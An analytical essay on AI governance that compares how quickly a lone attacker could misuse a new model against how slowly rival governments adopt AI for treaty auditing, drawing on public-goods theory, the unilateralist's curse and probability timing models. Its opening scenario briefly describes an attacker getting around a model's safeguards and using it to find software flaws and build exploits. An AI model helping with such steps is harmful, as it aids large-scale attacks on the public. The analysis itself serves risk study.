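# Unilateral use of dangerous AI versus mutual adoption of coordinating AI

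## Two uses of the same AI and the argument about which comes first

General-purpose AI models can help people who want to do damage and governments that want to cooperate. An argument in AI governance (the study of how societies should steer AI) is that the damage will tend to come first, less because of what the models can do than because of who must agree before anyone uses them. A single attacker needs nobody's agreement, but rival governments that want an AI system to help them keep a bargain must each trust it, buy it, approve it and build it into the way they work. If either refuses, nothing changes for either of them.

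### From the day of release

Suppose a developer releases a new model that can read a program's code and find mistakes that would let an intruder in. The same model can read thousands of pages of inspection logs and shipping records and pick out entries that conflict with an agreement.

The attacker opens an account or, if the developer allows it, downloads the model. They then get around any safeguards and have the model look for a flaw in a widely used program. Next, the attacker needs an exploit (code that takes advantage of the flaw), a list of machines that run the program and can be reached from outside, and a plan for what to do once inside.

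Current models can already find software flaws. In *AgentCyberRange* (2026), a benchmark that tests AI agents on realistic computer systems, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 found a previously unknown flaw that let an outsider write files to a machine running ComfyUI, a popular tool for building AI image and video workflows. The researchers confirmed by hand that the bugs they counted as new were previously unknown and exploitable. Most agents did much better at breaking into web applications once someone told them which addresses were vulnerable, so finding the vulnerable address was a large part of the difficulty.

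An attacker can skip the search for a vulnerability by waiting for the software maker to publish a patch, since the patch shows where the vulnerability was. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026), a game-theoretic paper on how AI developers should time their releases, reports that turning a published patch into a working exploit used to take days or weeks and now takes hours.

The United States and China, a real example of two such governments, agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI in November (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*). In November their presidents agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI. Neither side has explained how that will work in practice, according to Udinmwen (2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

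The two governments may want to go further and have Monday's model check the records that each keeps under an agreement. In Washington, an office would have to decide that it wants the tool and find the money. Someone would test the model on the kind of records it will check. A contracting officer would buy it, a security official would accept the risk of running it on a government network, and lawyers would settle how much weight its findings should carry. Beijing would go through a similar process under its own rules.

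Other steps require the governments to act together. They have to agree which records to exchange, whose model to use, how each can check that the other hasn't tampered with it, and what to do when it flags a discrepancy. If the arrangement is a treaty, a legislature may have to vote. The arrangement has no effect until the records arrive, the model reads them, and at least one government acts differently because of the result. If Washington finishes its part in a year but Beijing never starts, the two governments still have no shared checking.

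The comparison favors the attacker in one respect. The attacker only has to break into a single company's server, which is a crime but far from a catastrophe, whereas governments have to get an agreement working. For a fair comparison, the two outcomes must be defined so that they are similarly significant.

### Four terms

*Dangerous use* means using AI to cause large-scale harm, especially through cyberattacks or biological or chemical weapons. The term describes what someone does with a model, so the same model can have both harmless and dangerous uses. An ordinary theft committed with AI help does not count because the harm is too small.

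*Coordinating AI* means AI that helps parties reach, check or keep agreements, for example by negotiating, mediating or auditing compliance. It can still have bad results. Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), which favours building such tools, warns that some could help small cliques gain and keep power, and that tools for making binding commitments could start a race to extort others with credible threats.

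The *capability date* is the date on which AI can first do a task well enough for the use in question. The required reliability depends on the use. An attacker who can try a thousand targets may accept a model that fails on nearly all of them, while a government that relies on a model to accuse a rival of cheating needs it to be right almost every time. A newly released model that can do both tasks to some degree may therefore have reached the capability date for attack but still be some way from the one for auditing a treaty.

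The *adoption lag* is the time from the capability date to the first use that has the effect in question. A government's lag continues past a signed contract or a pilot project, because neither helps anyone keep an agreement. An attacker's lag includes any time spent waiting for access and continues past the first break-in. *The Oracle's Gambit* proposes that developers give defenders a new model before the public gets it, which would lengthen the attacker's lag without changing the capability date.

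### Two meanings of "AI verification"

Verification means checking whether a party keeps to agreed rules. In discussions of AI and treaties, "AI verification" can mean using AI to check compliance with an agreement on any subject, or checking AI itself, with tools that may contain no AI.

AI might be used to check compliance with arms control treaties. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), the two looked identical from outside but had different warheads, so inspectors needed an inventive way to tell them apart. Inspectors today might give a model satellite pictures, factory records and instrument readings and ask it which missile they point to. Forethought suggests that AI could improve such monitoring systems, or serve as an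 arms inspector that both sides trust not to leak what it sees.

When AI is what's being checked, the rule might ban military work in civilian data centres, or ban training a certain type of model. The working paper *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes one way to gather the evidence. Devices tap the network inside a data centre and record what its machines have been computing. The records can identify each pass of data through a model and link it to a specific piece of hardware and time. Further measures, such as repeating some computations on separate trusted machines, guard against cheating and leaks.

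Such evidence is secret, but Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, argues that cryptography offers a way around this problem. One party runs agreed code on its private data and shows the other only the result and proof that the right code ran on the right data. The non-profit OpenMined, the UK's AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic have demonstrated a version in which several organisations inspected the code together and then ran it on data that each kept private.

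The demonstration relied on confidential computing, a kind of protection that some commercial chips now offer. Harack thinks this is probably good enough for commercial models but would not count on it to protect state secrets from a determined American or Chinese effort to break it. For state secrets, he describes a stronger design. As a state's computers work, they produce cryptographic commitments, which make any later change to the data detectable without revealing the data. The state later brings the data to a secure data centre that both sides oversee. The commitments show whether the data are the originals, the tests run there, and only the verdict leaves the building. He estimates that a more complete and robust set of such tools would take a few years of research, engineering and policymaking.

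Other researchers also consider this work unfinished. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* notes that nuclear verification relies on physical measurements that trained experts can confirm against objective standards, and that nothing comparable yet exists for detecting whether an AI system will cause harm. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) describe three approaches, based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure, and say the mechanisms differ in maturity and need more testing. Harack and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, add that investing now could reduce the costs and security concerns that hinder later agreements.

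The argument about which comes first concerns AI that does the checking, negotiating or mediating. The slow progress of tools for inspecting data centres is therefore poor evidence about how long a ministry would take to adopt a model that reads fishing records. The recent American and Chinese understandings are also poor evidence, because they are agreements about AI and nothing reported about them involves using AI to do the checking.

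The two activities overlap when rival governments want to rely on the same AI inspector. Before they do, each will want to verify exactly which model is running and that nobody has altered it. Harack lists this sort of assurance among the things his tools could provide. So for a high-stakes agreement, the adoption lag of coordinating AI may include a wait for the tools that verify AI.

### The argument in four premises

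With these terms in place, the argument runs as follows.

1. One actor is enough to cause large-scale harm with AI.
2. Coordination needs every necessary party.
3. Governments adopt coordinating AI slowly.
4. The capabilities for dangerous use and for coordination arrive at about the same time.

Therefore the harms of dangerous use come before the benefits of coordinating AI.

The argument has a small gap, because the fact that one attacker is enough doesn't show that the attacker will act quickly. For the conclusion to follow, "slowly" in premise 3 has to mean more slowly than the fastest attacker who is both willing and able to do large-scale harm.

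Premise 1 would be false if large-scale harm required many people. A lone attacker with an excellent model might still need a skilled team, materials that suppliers will not sell, or continued service from a developer who can close the account. The premise would also be false if defenders reliably kept attacks by single actors small.

Premise 2 is close to true by definition if it is about agreements, since nobody can make a bargain alone. But the argument depends on the stronger claim that every party has to adopt the AI. That claim could be false, because an agreement between two parties might need only one user of the technology. One government might check a rival's compliance by running a model on its own satellite images, or a neutral body might run the tool and give both sides a report.

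One well-documented case of a foreign ministry or arms control agency putting such a tool to real use within weeks of its capability date would weaken premise 3, and several would refute it. The research so far covers government adoption of AI more broadly, and its findings are mixed. Vaintrob (2025) argues in *The AI Adoption Gap* that the US federal government is falling behind the private sector in adopting AI. A year later, Brookings found in *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) that adoption had sped up, though bottlenecks remained and a handful of large agencies accounted for much of the use. Both describe a government using AI for its own work, which is easier than sharing a tool with an adversary.

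Premise 4 can fail in either direction, with opposite results. If coordinating AI becomes good enough well before AI that can do large-scale harm, governments get a head start, and a long enough one would make up for their slowness. In *AI for AI safety*, Carlsmith (2025) raises the possibility that AI can help with coordination at a lower level of capability than it needs for safety research. That leaves open how coordination compares with hacking or weapons work, but it is a reason not to assume that all useful capabilities arrive together. If coordinating AI instead arrives much later, because auditing a treaty requires so much reliability, harms still come first, but the argument is wrong about why, since they would come first even if governments moved as fast as any attacker.

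Carlsmith distinguishes a similar pair of worries. One is that the capabilities needed for safety work will arrive much later than those that speed up AI development. The other is that even without such a delay, there will be too little time to use them. The first worry is about when capabilities arrive, while the second is closer to a worry about the lag before they are used, although a ministry could have years to use them and still waste that time.

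### A strong claim and a weak one

People who accept the conclusion may be accepting the strong claim that adoption lag alone decides the order, or the weak claim that it matters as well as capability. The weak claim is hard to deny, because each use by definition has its first effect on its capability date plus its adoption lag, so a change in either can change which effect comes first. How much the lag matters remains open.

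The strong claim could be true in two ways. The capability dates might coincide, as in premise 4, so that only the lags determine which use comes first. Bringing coordinating AI forward by enough could then still reverse the order, and Forethought's case for speeding up helpful tools would still hold. Alternatively, the governments' lag might exceed the attacker's by so much that no realistic head start in capability could close the gap. A better treaty auditor delivered a year sooner would then sit unused for a year longer, and only work on adoption would help.

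## How many actors a harm or an agreement needs

One attacker may be enough to cause a disaster, while an agreement takes at least two parties. Economists who study public goods (things that benefit everyone in a group, including members who didn't help provide them) can make this contrast precise by identifying the rule that combines members' contributions into the shared result.

### Sums, minimums and maximums

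The economist Jack Hirshleifer compared three such rules in 1983. Let xᵢ be what member i contributes and X the amount of the good that everybody gets.

- Under the ordinary rule, contributions add up: X = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ.
- Under the weakest-link rule, only the smallest contribution counts: X = min(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ).
- Under the best-shot rule, only the largest counts: X = max(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ).

If three members contribute 2, 6 and 10, the sum is 18, the minimum 2 and the maximum 10.

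Hirshleifer illustrated the weakest link with Anarchia, an island where each landowner decides how high a dyke to build on their own land. Water comes in over the lowest dyke and floods everyone. *Flooding and the weak link game* (2012), an economics blog post, considers four landowners. If three build high, the fourth does best to build high too, since a low dyke would flood their own land. But if one builds low, the others will flood whatever they do, so they may as well build low and save the work. Everyone building high and everyone building low are both Nash equilibria, meaning that nobody can do better by changing only their own choice. Hirshleifer expected people to reach the equilibrium where everyone builds high. According to the post, many later experiments found that groups usually reach a worse outcome.

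It seems to matter whether people can see each other's choices. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* applies the three rules to computer security. In its weakest-link model, two people who choose at the same time can settle at any level of effort from zero up to the most the less motivated one would want. If one chooses first and the other sees that choice, only the highest of those levels remains an equilibrium, because the first person knows the second will match it.

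Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) tested the theory on people in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*. The theory predicts that free riding (leaving others to contribute) will be least common under the weakest-link rule and most common under the best-shot rule. Subjects played under all three rules, taking turns in one design and submitting simultaneous sealed bids in another. Their behaviour strongly confirmed the predictions under every rule when they took turns, but only partly approached the theoretical ideal when they used sealed bids.

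For two governments deciding whether to adopt a shared AI tool, this result favours visible moves over simultaneous secret ones. In the experiment, though, the player who moves second can see what the other has put in. Diplomacy is harder in this respect, because a government that sees its rival approve an AI auditor still has to guess whether the rival will act on the auditor's findings.

The economist Scott Barrett sorted international problems by the same rules in a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006). Cuts in greenhouse gases add up, since it makes no difference where they happen. The polio vaccines were best shots, because one American charity paid for the research and the whole world now uses the results. Eradicating a disease is a weakest-link problem, because the disease survives if a single country fails to get rid of it.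 Barrett puts defence against bioterrorism in the same class, since a pathogen released in any country would endanger all the others. No country can count on the rest to prevent an attack, so he expects governments to spend less on prevention and more on limiting the damage, for example by stockpiling vaccines.

Many real cases fall between a sum and a minimum. For these, Hirshleifer (1985), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, ranks the contributions from smallest to largest and gives each a weight: X = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ. Giving every contribution a weight of 1 produces the sum, and giving the smallest a weight of 1 and the rest 0 produces the minimum. With weights of 1, ½ and ¼, the contributions of 2, 6 and 10 come to 7.5. An extra unit from the weakest member then adds four times as much as one from the strongest, but the strongest member's effort still raises the total. Arce and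 Sandler (2001), in *Transnational public goods*, list computer viruses and dyke building among the intermediate problems. If they are right, a country that secures its own hospitals and power stations gains some protection from cyberattacks even when its neighbours do nothing.

### One rule with opposite defaults

Safety from attack and agreement between rivals both follow the minimum rule, at least roughly. If 99 people who could carry out an attack hold back and one doesn't, the attack happens, so safety depends on the least restrained actor. An agreement likewise depends on the least willing party.

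Refraining from an attack takes no effort, and most people with access to a powerful model will never consider one. But an agreement requires every party to act. Inertia and distraction therefore make both attacks and agreements less likely.

Two hypothetical examples show how the number of actors matters. Suppose 100 people could each carry out a large-scale attack, and each independently has a 1% chance of doing so. The chance that none of them attacks is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the chance of at least one attack is about 63%. Now suppose each government in a negotiation independently has an 80% chance of accepting the terms. The chance that both accept is 0.8², or 64%, if there are two governments, but the chance that all accept falls to 0.8⁵, or about 33%, if there are five. Each of the five would need about a 91% chance of accepting to bring the chance of agreement back to 64%.

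With these numbers, a deal between two governments is about as likely as an attack. An attack needs only one actor and a deal needs both governments, but that difference alone doesn't make harm more likely than cooperation. Harm becomes more likely when there are very many potential attackers, even if each is very unlikely to act. If only ten people had the capability, the chance of an attack would fall to about 10%. It would fall to about the same level if 100 people still had the capability but safeguards cut each one's chance of attacking to 0.1%.

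Independence is a strong assumption. Would-be attackers may all depend on the same model, so that one safeguard stops them all or one published way around it helps them all. Governments may all respond to the same crisis. The middle column below shows the result when there is a 50% chance that one common draw settles what everyone does and a 50% chance that each actor decides alone.

| Event | All decide alone | Half the time, one common draw | Always one common draw |
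|---|---|---|---|
| At least one of 100 people attacks | 63% | 32% | 1% |
| Two governments both accept | 64% | 72% | 80% |
| Five governments all accept | 33% | 56% | 80% |

Positive correlation therefore makes at least one attack less likely and an agreement more likely. It also makes attacks come in clusters. The expected number of attacks is one in every column, but in the right-hand column this comes from a 1% chance of a hundred attacks at once, which could be far worse than a single attack.

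Rivals' decisions may also be negatively correlated, if each distrusts terms that the other likes. Two governments that each accept 80% of possible deals could then agree on as few as 60% of them, and five such governments could agree on none.

Smallpox eradication is a good reason not to assume that governments decide independently. Every country had to eliminate the disease. If 50 countries had each decided independently, with an 80% chance of taking part, the chance that all of them would do so would have been about 1 in 70,000. But the campaign succeeded, though narrowly. Barrett explains that a country's reasons to eliminate a disease can grow as others eliminate it. The last country to do so ends the disease for good and never has to vaccinate again. Foreign money also helped poor countries that could not have managed alone.

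This worked because the last country wanted to finish the job. If it had preferred to do nothing even after every other country had acted, the problem would have been a prisoners' dilemma, in which each party does better by not cooperating whatever the others do, and somebody would have had to enforce the agreement. The same distinction applies to AI that checks compliance. Two governments that both want to keep an agreement, if each can see that the other is keeping it, mainly need to coordinate. A government that hopes to cheat while the tool monitors its rival will need another reason to adopt it.

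### Honest mistakes about what to release

People who mean well can produce a result similar to the one in the attack example, where the 1% might stand for malice. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse*, imagine N agents who can each take some step alone, such as publishing a discovery with dangerous uses. Each agent will take the step if they think it would be good for everyone. Their estimate of its value is the true value, V\*, plus a random error. If the step is harmful (V\* is below zero), an agent goes ahead by mistake with probability p = 1 − F(−V\*), where F(z) is the chance that the error is no larger than z. The chance that at least one agent goes ahead is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ, the same formula as for the attackers.

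Suppose the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and the true value of the step is −1. A single agent then mistakenly takes the step about 16% of the time. The chance that at least one agent does so is about 50% with four agents and 58% with five. The risk rises even though no one in the model is selfish or biased, because the most optimistic agent decides for everyone.

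Bostrom and colleagues point out that the same problem occurs in reverse when any one agent can block a step, as when every signatory has to ratify a treaty before it takes effect. If an agreement has a true value of +1 and the errors are as before, at least one of five well-meaning parties will wrongly reject it, and so block it, 58% of the time, compared with 29% for two parties.

The model fits a developer's decision to release an AI system much better than it fits an attack, because a terrorist isn't trying to estimate the common good and getting it wrong. Several developers may have similar systems and sincerely disagree about whether it is safe to publish the weights (the numbers that let anyone run a system on their own machines). The least worried developer decides the outcome for everyone, and may increase the number of people with a dangerous capability from a handful to thousands.

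As a remedy, Bostrom and colleagues propose that agents become less willing to act alone when others could do the same, for example by sharing information, holding a vote or raising their threshold for acting. In one version of the model, a lone agent should act if it estimates the action's value to be above zero, but each of four agents should wait for an estimate above 1.

A post on the forum LessWrong, *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, stresses that the curse depends on agents acting on their own impression without considering what the inaction of others suggests. A rational agent would reason that its choice matters only if nobody else acts, in which case the others probably have doubts. The post considers 15 agents whose impressions are right 75% of the time and who go ahead when they think a step is more likely good than bad. In equilibrium, an agent with a favourable impression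 acts only about 15% of the time. By the post's formulas, a harmful step then goes ahead about 43% of the time, against 99% if everyone follows their impression. A majority vote would get it wrong less than 2% of the time, so even agents who reason carefully do much better when they communicate.

Real people fall between these extremes. In *It Only Takes One*, Lewis, Allen and colleagues (2024) ran eight experiments with 1,518 participants and three supplementary studies with 847 more. Some presented scenarios to elected policymakers, doctors, AI researchers, lawyers and judges, and others had members of the public play games for money. People often took a step that looked only slightly better than the alternative, even though others might have known more. But they also disliked being solely responsible for a bad outcome, which sometimes stopped them from taking steps that looked good. The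 first tendency was usually stronger, so people acted alone too often. Fear of responsibility reduced the problem when only a few people could act and they knew the stakes were high.

In *Unilateralist*, Baldava rebuilt one of the games as a computer simulation. A prize is in box A or box B, and each player gets a private hint with a stated reliability between 51% and 100%. The group opens A unless at least one player insists on B. According to formulas Baldava fitted to the experimental data, with one cent at stake the average player insists on B once the hint is about 76% reliable in a group of three, and about 77% in a group of 40. The best threshold is about 75% for a group of three and about 96% for a group of 40, so small groups come close to the right level of caution while large ones fall well short of it. This suggests that the curse is a smaller worry when three or four companies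 have a capability than when dozens do, provided the companies behave like the players and don't have a commercial reason to go first.

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the argument but thinks existing institutions often limit the curse. For example, a researcher who finds a promising drug molecule with possible side effects should usually pass it on, because later stages of testing are designed to find such dangers. He thinks the curse matters most for rare but extreme disasters, poorly regulated areas and new technologies, and he names future AI as an example of all three. A model with public weights fits his worry well, since the release can't be undone if later testing finds a danger.

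*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a forum post, goes further and argues that the world needs more people who act alone, such as Harriet Tubman, who helped people escape from slavery, and Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who distrusted a warning of an American missile attack. According to the post, loyalty, punishment and the wish to fit in already hold people back, so another rule favouring conformity would mostly slow progress. Bostrom and colleagues admit that history may not support their principle of conformity, which seems to imply that Galileo should have obeyed the Church. They reply that past gains may have been lucky, or that the curse may have offset too much deference to authority.

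The post makes an exception for areas such as weapons technology, where it says people already understand the potential harms and altruists acting alone are at most a minor factor. This exception covers deliberate attacks, but it applies much less clearly to releasing a general-purpose model, which people might use for medicine, ordinary programming or an attack.

### Attacks that need a team

The argument's first premise is that one actor is enough to cause large-scale harm with AI. But many attacks take more than one person, and a single member can make a team fail. Bostrom and colleagues mention a cartel of mafia bosses, any of whom can destroy it by walking away. Any member of a terrorist group may also be able to destroy it by losing heart or talking to the police.

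Suppose each of the 100 would-be attackers needs three helpers, and each helper has a 50% chance of joining and staying loyal. Each attacker's chance of success drops from 1% to 0.125%, and the chance of at least one attack drops from 63% to about 12%. If AI can do the work of those three helpers, the chance of at least one attack returns to 63%, even though no more people want to cause harm. Much of the case for premise 1 therefore depends on how far AI replaces skilled accomplices.

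Suppliers are a less reliable obstacle than accomplices because an attacker can often try another supplier. If ten companies sell a necessary material and each has a 10% chance of failing to spot a dangerous buyer, an attacker who tries all ten has about a 65% chance of getting past at least one. Screening is therefore also a weakest-link problem, unless only one or two companies can supply what the attacker needs.

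Starting an attack also doesn't guarantee large-scale harm. Varian models a contest in which a system's chance of failure depends on the attacker's effort minus the defender's. Each side weighs the cost of effort against what it would gain from winning. If the defender has the lower ratio of cost to gain, the attacker gives up and the defender makes just enough effort to deter an attack. If the attacker has the lower ratio, the defender has to make the maximum effort and the attacker keeps attacking. With many potential attackers, the defender has to deter the most motivated of them, so one unusually determined person can still matter more than all the others.

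Premise 1 is therefore most plausible for attacks that a person can carry out through software, against targets whose owners have little reason or money to defend them. It is less plausible for attacks that need laboratory skills, several accomplices or materials that few companies sell.

### Agreements that don't need everyone

The second premise is that coordination needs every necessary party. There may be only two, and Barrett gives a reason why two-party agreements are easier to enforce as well as easier to reach. He imagines the United States and Canada cleaning up the Great Lakes. Each would most like to keep polluting while the other cuts back. They can agree that the deal starts only when both have ratified it, and that each will comply only while the other does. The threat to stop is credible because neither gains by cutting pollution alone. In a larger group, abandoning the agreement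 to punish one cheat would also hurt everyone who had kept to it, including those doing the punishing. Other countries went ahead with the Kyoto Protocol on climate change even after the United States stayed out.

An agreement between two governments may need more than two approvals, since a legislature that has to approve the deal can also block it. If two governments and two legislatures each have an independent 80% chance of agreeing, the chance that all four agree is 41%.

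A larger agreement can avoid the need for unanimity if it can work with only some of its possible members. If five governments are each 80% likely to join and any three are enough, the chance of success is 94%, compared with 33% if all five must join. But this helps only if the members can replace one another. If two of the five are rivals who must both join, the chance of success can't exceed the 64% chance that both will, however willing the other three are. An agreement between the United States and China on military AI would likewise need both countries.

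An agreement that leaves out an essential party may achieve little. After the United States declined to ratify the Kyoto Protocol, the treaty could not take effect without Russia. Russia ratified it and it took effect, but Barrett argued that without the United States it would make no material difference to atmospheric greenhouse gas levels. Similarly, a coalition without a major military power could agree to use an AI auditor and still have no influence over the programme that most worried its members.

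Some jobs need much less agreement. One country with good satellites can monitor many others, so monitoring is closer to a best-shot good. Groups can also share a cost that no single member would pay, as European countries did with the CERN physics laboratory. If an AI mediator were expensive to build but cheap to share, a few willing governments could build it and offer it to the rest, though the rivals would still have to decide whether to trust it.

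Institutions can also make acceptance the default. Countries normally have to opt in to a treaty, but under the constitution of the World Health Organization, regulations that its assembly adopts bind every member that doesn't explicitly reject them. Under a similar rule for AI monitoring, governments that never made a decision would count as having accepted, though a rival that objected could still opt out.

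## How adoption lag and capability dates decide the order

A government that is 80% likely to accept an agreement may take a month or ten years to do so. Whether harm or coordination comes first depends on how many actors have to act and how long each one takes. A simple timing model combines the two.

Let D be the capability date for dangerous use, and let a₁, a₂, …, aₙ be the adoption lags of n attackers. Harm comes as soon as the fastest attacker succeeds:

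Date of first harm = D + min(a₁, a₂, …, aₙ)

Let C be the capability date for coordinating AI, and let g₁, g₂, …, gₘ be the times that m necessary governments need for their own parts of the adoption. Some joint steps, such as exchanging records, may have to wait until every government is ready. If these take J months, then:

Date of first coordination = C + max(g₁, g₂, …, gₘ) + J

### The fastest attacker against the slowest government

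Suppose both capabilities arrive on the same day, there are no joint steps, and the times taken by the m governments and n attackers are independent draws from the same distribution. A typical government is then as fast as a typical attacker, but coordination comes first only if every government finishes before any attacker does. Every group of m actors is equally likely to take the first m places, and only one such group consists of all the governments. The chance that coordination comes first is therefore 1 divided by "n + m choose m", the number of ways to pick m actors out of n + m.

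With 20 attackers and two governments, 22 × 21 / 2 = 231 different pairs could be the first two to adopt, and coordination comes first only if that pair is the two governments, a 1 in 231 chance. With a single attacker the chance is 1 in 3, and with 20 attackers and five governments it is 1 in 53,130. These odds are the same whether a typical actor takes a week or a decade to adopt. The argument's third premise requires only that governments be slower than the fastest attacker, and they can be without being slower than the average one.

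Calculating actual times requires choosing a distribution for the lags. A simple choice is the exponential, in which anyone who hasn't finished has the same chance of finishing in the next month, however long they have been trying. If lags average 24 months, the fastest of 20 attackers succeeds after an average of 24 / 20 = 1.2 months. The faster of two governments adopts the tool after an average of 12 months and the other takes a further 24, so both have adopted it after an average of 36 months. The 24 months, like the other inputs in this section, is an illustration and not an estimate.

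### What changes the odds

This example makes the strong assumption that all 20 attackers eventually attack. In the earlier example of 100 people who each had a 1% chance of attacking, only one attacks on average, and often nobody does. Suppose each of two governments also has an 80% chance of ever accepting, and the attackers and governments that do act all draw their times from the same distribution. Then an attack comes first 53% of the time, coordination comes first 34% of the time, and neither ever happens 13% of the time. The result therefore depends heavily on how many people would actually attack.

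Attackers may also need a minimum time to prepare. The exponential distribution allows some of them to succeed almost at once, but an attack that needs laboratory work or a recruited team can't happen that fast. If each of the 20 attackers needs at least 12 months and the exponential wait begins only then, the first attack comes after 13.2 months on average, and the governments' chance of finishing first rises from 0.4% to 18%. Coordinating AI that arrived 12 months before the dangerous capability would have the same effect. If each government also needs at least 12 months, the two minimums cancel and the chance falls back to 0.4%.

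Correlated timing among the attackers helps the governments more than correlated timing between the governments themselves. If all 20 attackers are waiting for the same model and would strike at the same moment, they count as one attacker, and coordination has a 1 in 3 chance of coming first. If the two governments adopt at the same time but the attackers act independently, the chance is only 1 in 21. A delay that adds the same time to everyone's lag doesn't change the order.

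Governments can save time by taking steps in parallel. Suppose each government has four steps to complete, such as testing the tool and approving its security, and the time for each step is exponentially distributed with a mean of six months. If each government takes its steps one at a time, both will be ready after about 31 months on average. If both start all their steps at once, they will be ready after about 16. Joint steps can also overlap with domestic ones. In the earlier example, 12 months of joint work would delay coordination from month 36 to month 48 if it began only when both governments were ready, but to about month 37 if it began on the capability date. Even with these large savings, coordination would start long after an attack in the second month.

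### A test for what decides the order

Harm comes first if the following sum is positive:

(C − D) + (governments' total lag − fastest attacker's lag)

The first bracket is the gap between the capability dates, and the second is the gap between the adoption lags. A two-part test can show which gap decides the order. The first part holds the lags at their best estimates and varies the capability dates across the range that the evidence allows. The second part holds the dates fixed and varies the lags. If the order flips in only one part, the gap varied in that part decides it. If it flips in both, both gaps matter. If it flips in neither, no realistic change in the dates alone or the lags alone would reverse the order.

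With average lags of 1.2 months for the attacker and 36 months for the governments, the gap is about 35 months. If the evidence allows coordinating AI to arrive up to a year before or after the dangerous capability, harm still comes 23 to 47 months before coordination. If the capability dates coincide, but the governments' total lag could be anything from 6 to 60 months and the fastest attacker's anything from 1 to 12, the order can flip, because governments that take 6 months finish six months before an attacker that takes 12. Adoption lag therefore decides the order in this example. But if the capability dates could be four years apart in either direction, changing them could flip the order too, and the strong claim that lag alone decides it would fail.

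Averages can hide a change in the odds, so the table shows how often coordination comes first if coordinating AI has a head start in capability. As before, there are 20 attackers and two governments.

| Head start for coordinating AI | Chance that coordination comes first |
|---|---|
| None | 0.4% |
| 3 months | 3% |
| 12 months | 18% |
| 24 months | 42% |
| 36 months | 62% |

Coordinating AI needs a head start of about 28 months to have an even chance of being adopted before someone uses dangerous AI. With a one-year head start, dangerous use still usually comes first, but the good outcome is about 40 times as likely as with no head start.

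### How much a small speed-up can do

Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt are more optimistic about head starts, arguing in a March 2025 paper for Forethought that small speed-ups could put a risk-reducing capability ahead of the danger it addresses. When AI is improving quickly, models released a few months apart can differ greatly in ability. They think outsiders can speed up the most obviously profitable applications by only weeks or months, since companies are already building them, but might speed up applications that the market neglects by many months or even years. A tool for auditing treaties is plausibly one of the neglected applications, since it has few buyers.

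In the timing model, a small speed-up usually changes the order only if the two dates are already close. A three-month speed-up is enough if harm would otherwise come two months before coordination, but it will rarely help if the gap is 35 months. The model therefore supports Forethought's claim for some pairs of capabilities, but gives no reason to expect it to hold for an attack by one person and an agreement between rivals.

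Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt add in a footnote that having capabilities in the right order isn't enough, because people also need time to build the systems that depend on them. They also suggest working on barriers that have nothing to do with AI, for example by designing a better interface, building a trusted brand, or preparing important institutions to adopt a tool quickly. Work done before the capability date shortens the adoption lag. If a government needs 24 months to adopt a tool and can do the first 18 months' work before the tool is good enough, its lag is six months.

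Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025) applies similar reasoning to AI's effects on society as a whole. It treats the order of these effects as something people can change, and lists the time needed to deploy and adopt a technology alongside the technical advances it requires. It suggests investing in some technologies over others, and speeding up the adoption of some while slowing the adoption of others. This is close to the weak claim that adoption lag matters as well as capability.

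Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) also argues that speeding up a good technology is easier than slowing down a bad one, because a single developer can make a breakthrough without anyone's consent. This argument fits capability dates better than adoption lags. One developer's success is enough to produce a treaty auditor (a best-shot problem), but mutual adoption has to wait for the slowest rival (a weakest-link problem). Suppose two governments each take 24 months on average to adopt the auditor, and both are ready after 36 months on average. If a project cuts one government's average to 6 months, the average time until both are ready falls to about 25 months, and it can't fall below 24 however fast that government becomes. Cutting both governments' averages to 6 months would reduce it to nine.

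The appendices also explain why a head start may not last. Companies may soon build similar tools, or a new generation of AI may make the work obsolete. Forethought replies that even a brief lead is useful if it comes at a crucial time. It also expects work on negotiation tools to have little effect on the general pace of AI. This matters for the order because a project that brought both capability dates forward by a year would leave the time between them unchanged.

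Serious agreements between rivals are delayed partly because the technology isn't ready. Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* describes the security needed for high-stakes automated negotiation as impossible today, and confidential monitoring as technically difficult. It also expects diplomats to adopt such tools more slowly than businesses. It recommends starting AI arbitration early and with low stakes, since building trust and getting courts to recognise an AI's decisions could take a long time. An early start would shorten the adoption lag if governments and courts can do much of this work while the technology is still improving, but most of the lag will remain if they will only trust a finished tool after watching it for years.

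### Why diffusion may be slow

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect institutions to take much longer than the 24 months in these examples. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they distinguish four stages: new AI methods, products built with them, decisions by people and firms to use those products, and diffusion, the wider spread of use through society. Each stage has its own speed limit. They expect AI's large economic and social effects to take decades even if its methods improve quickly.

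Much of their evidence comes from decisions in which mistakes are costly. They reviewed about 50 uses of machine learning to predict people's behaviour or outcomes, including criminal risk and child maltreatment, and found that most rely on simple, decades-old statistical techniques. They also describe a hospital tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, that seemed accurate in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. It had learned partly from whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which may mean that the doctor already suspected an infection. An AI treaty auditor could fail in a similar way if its developers trained it on records of past violations, some of which existed only because inspectors were already suspicious.

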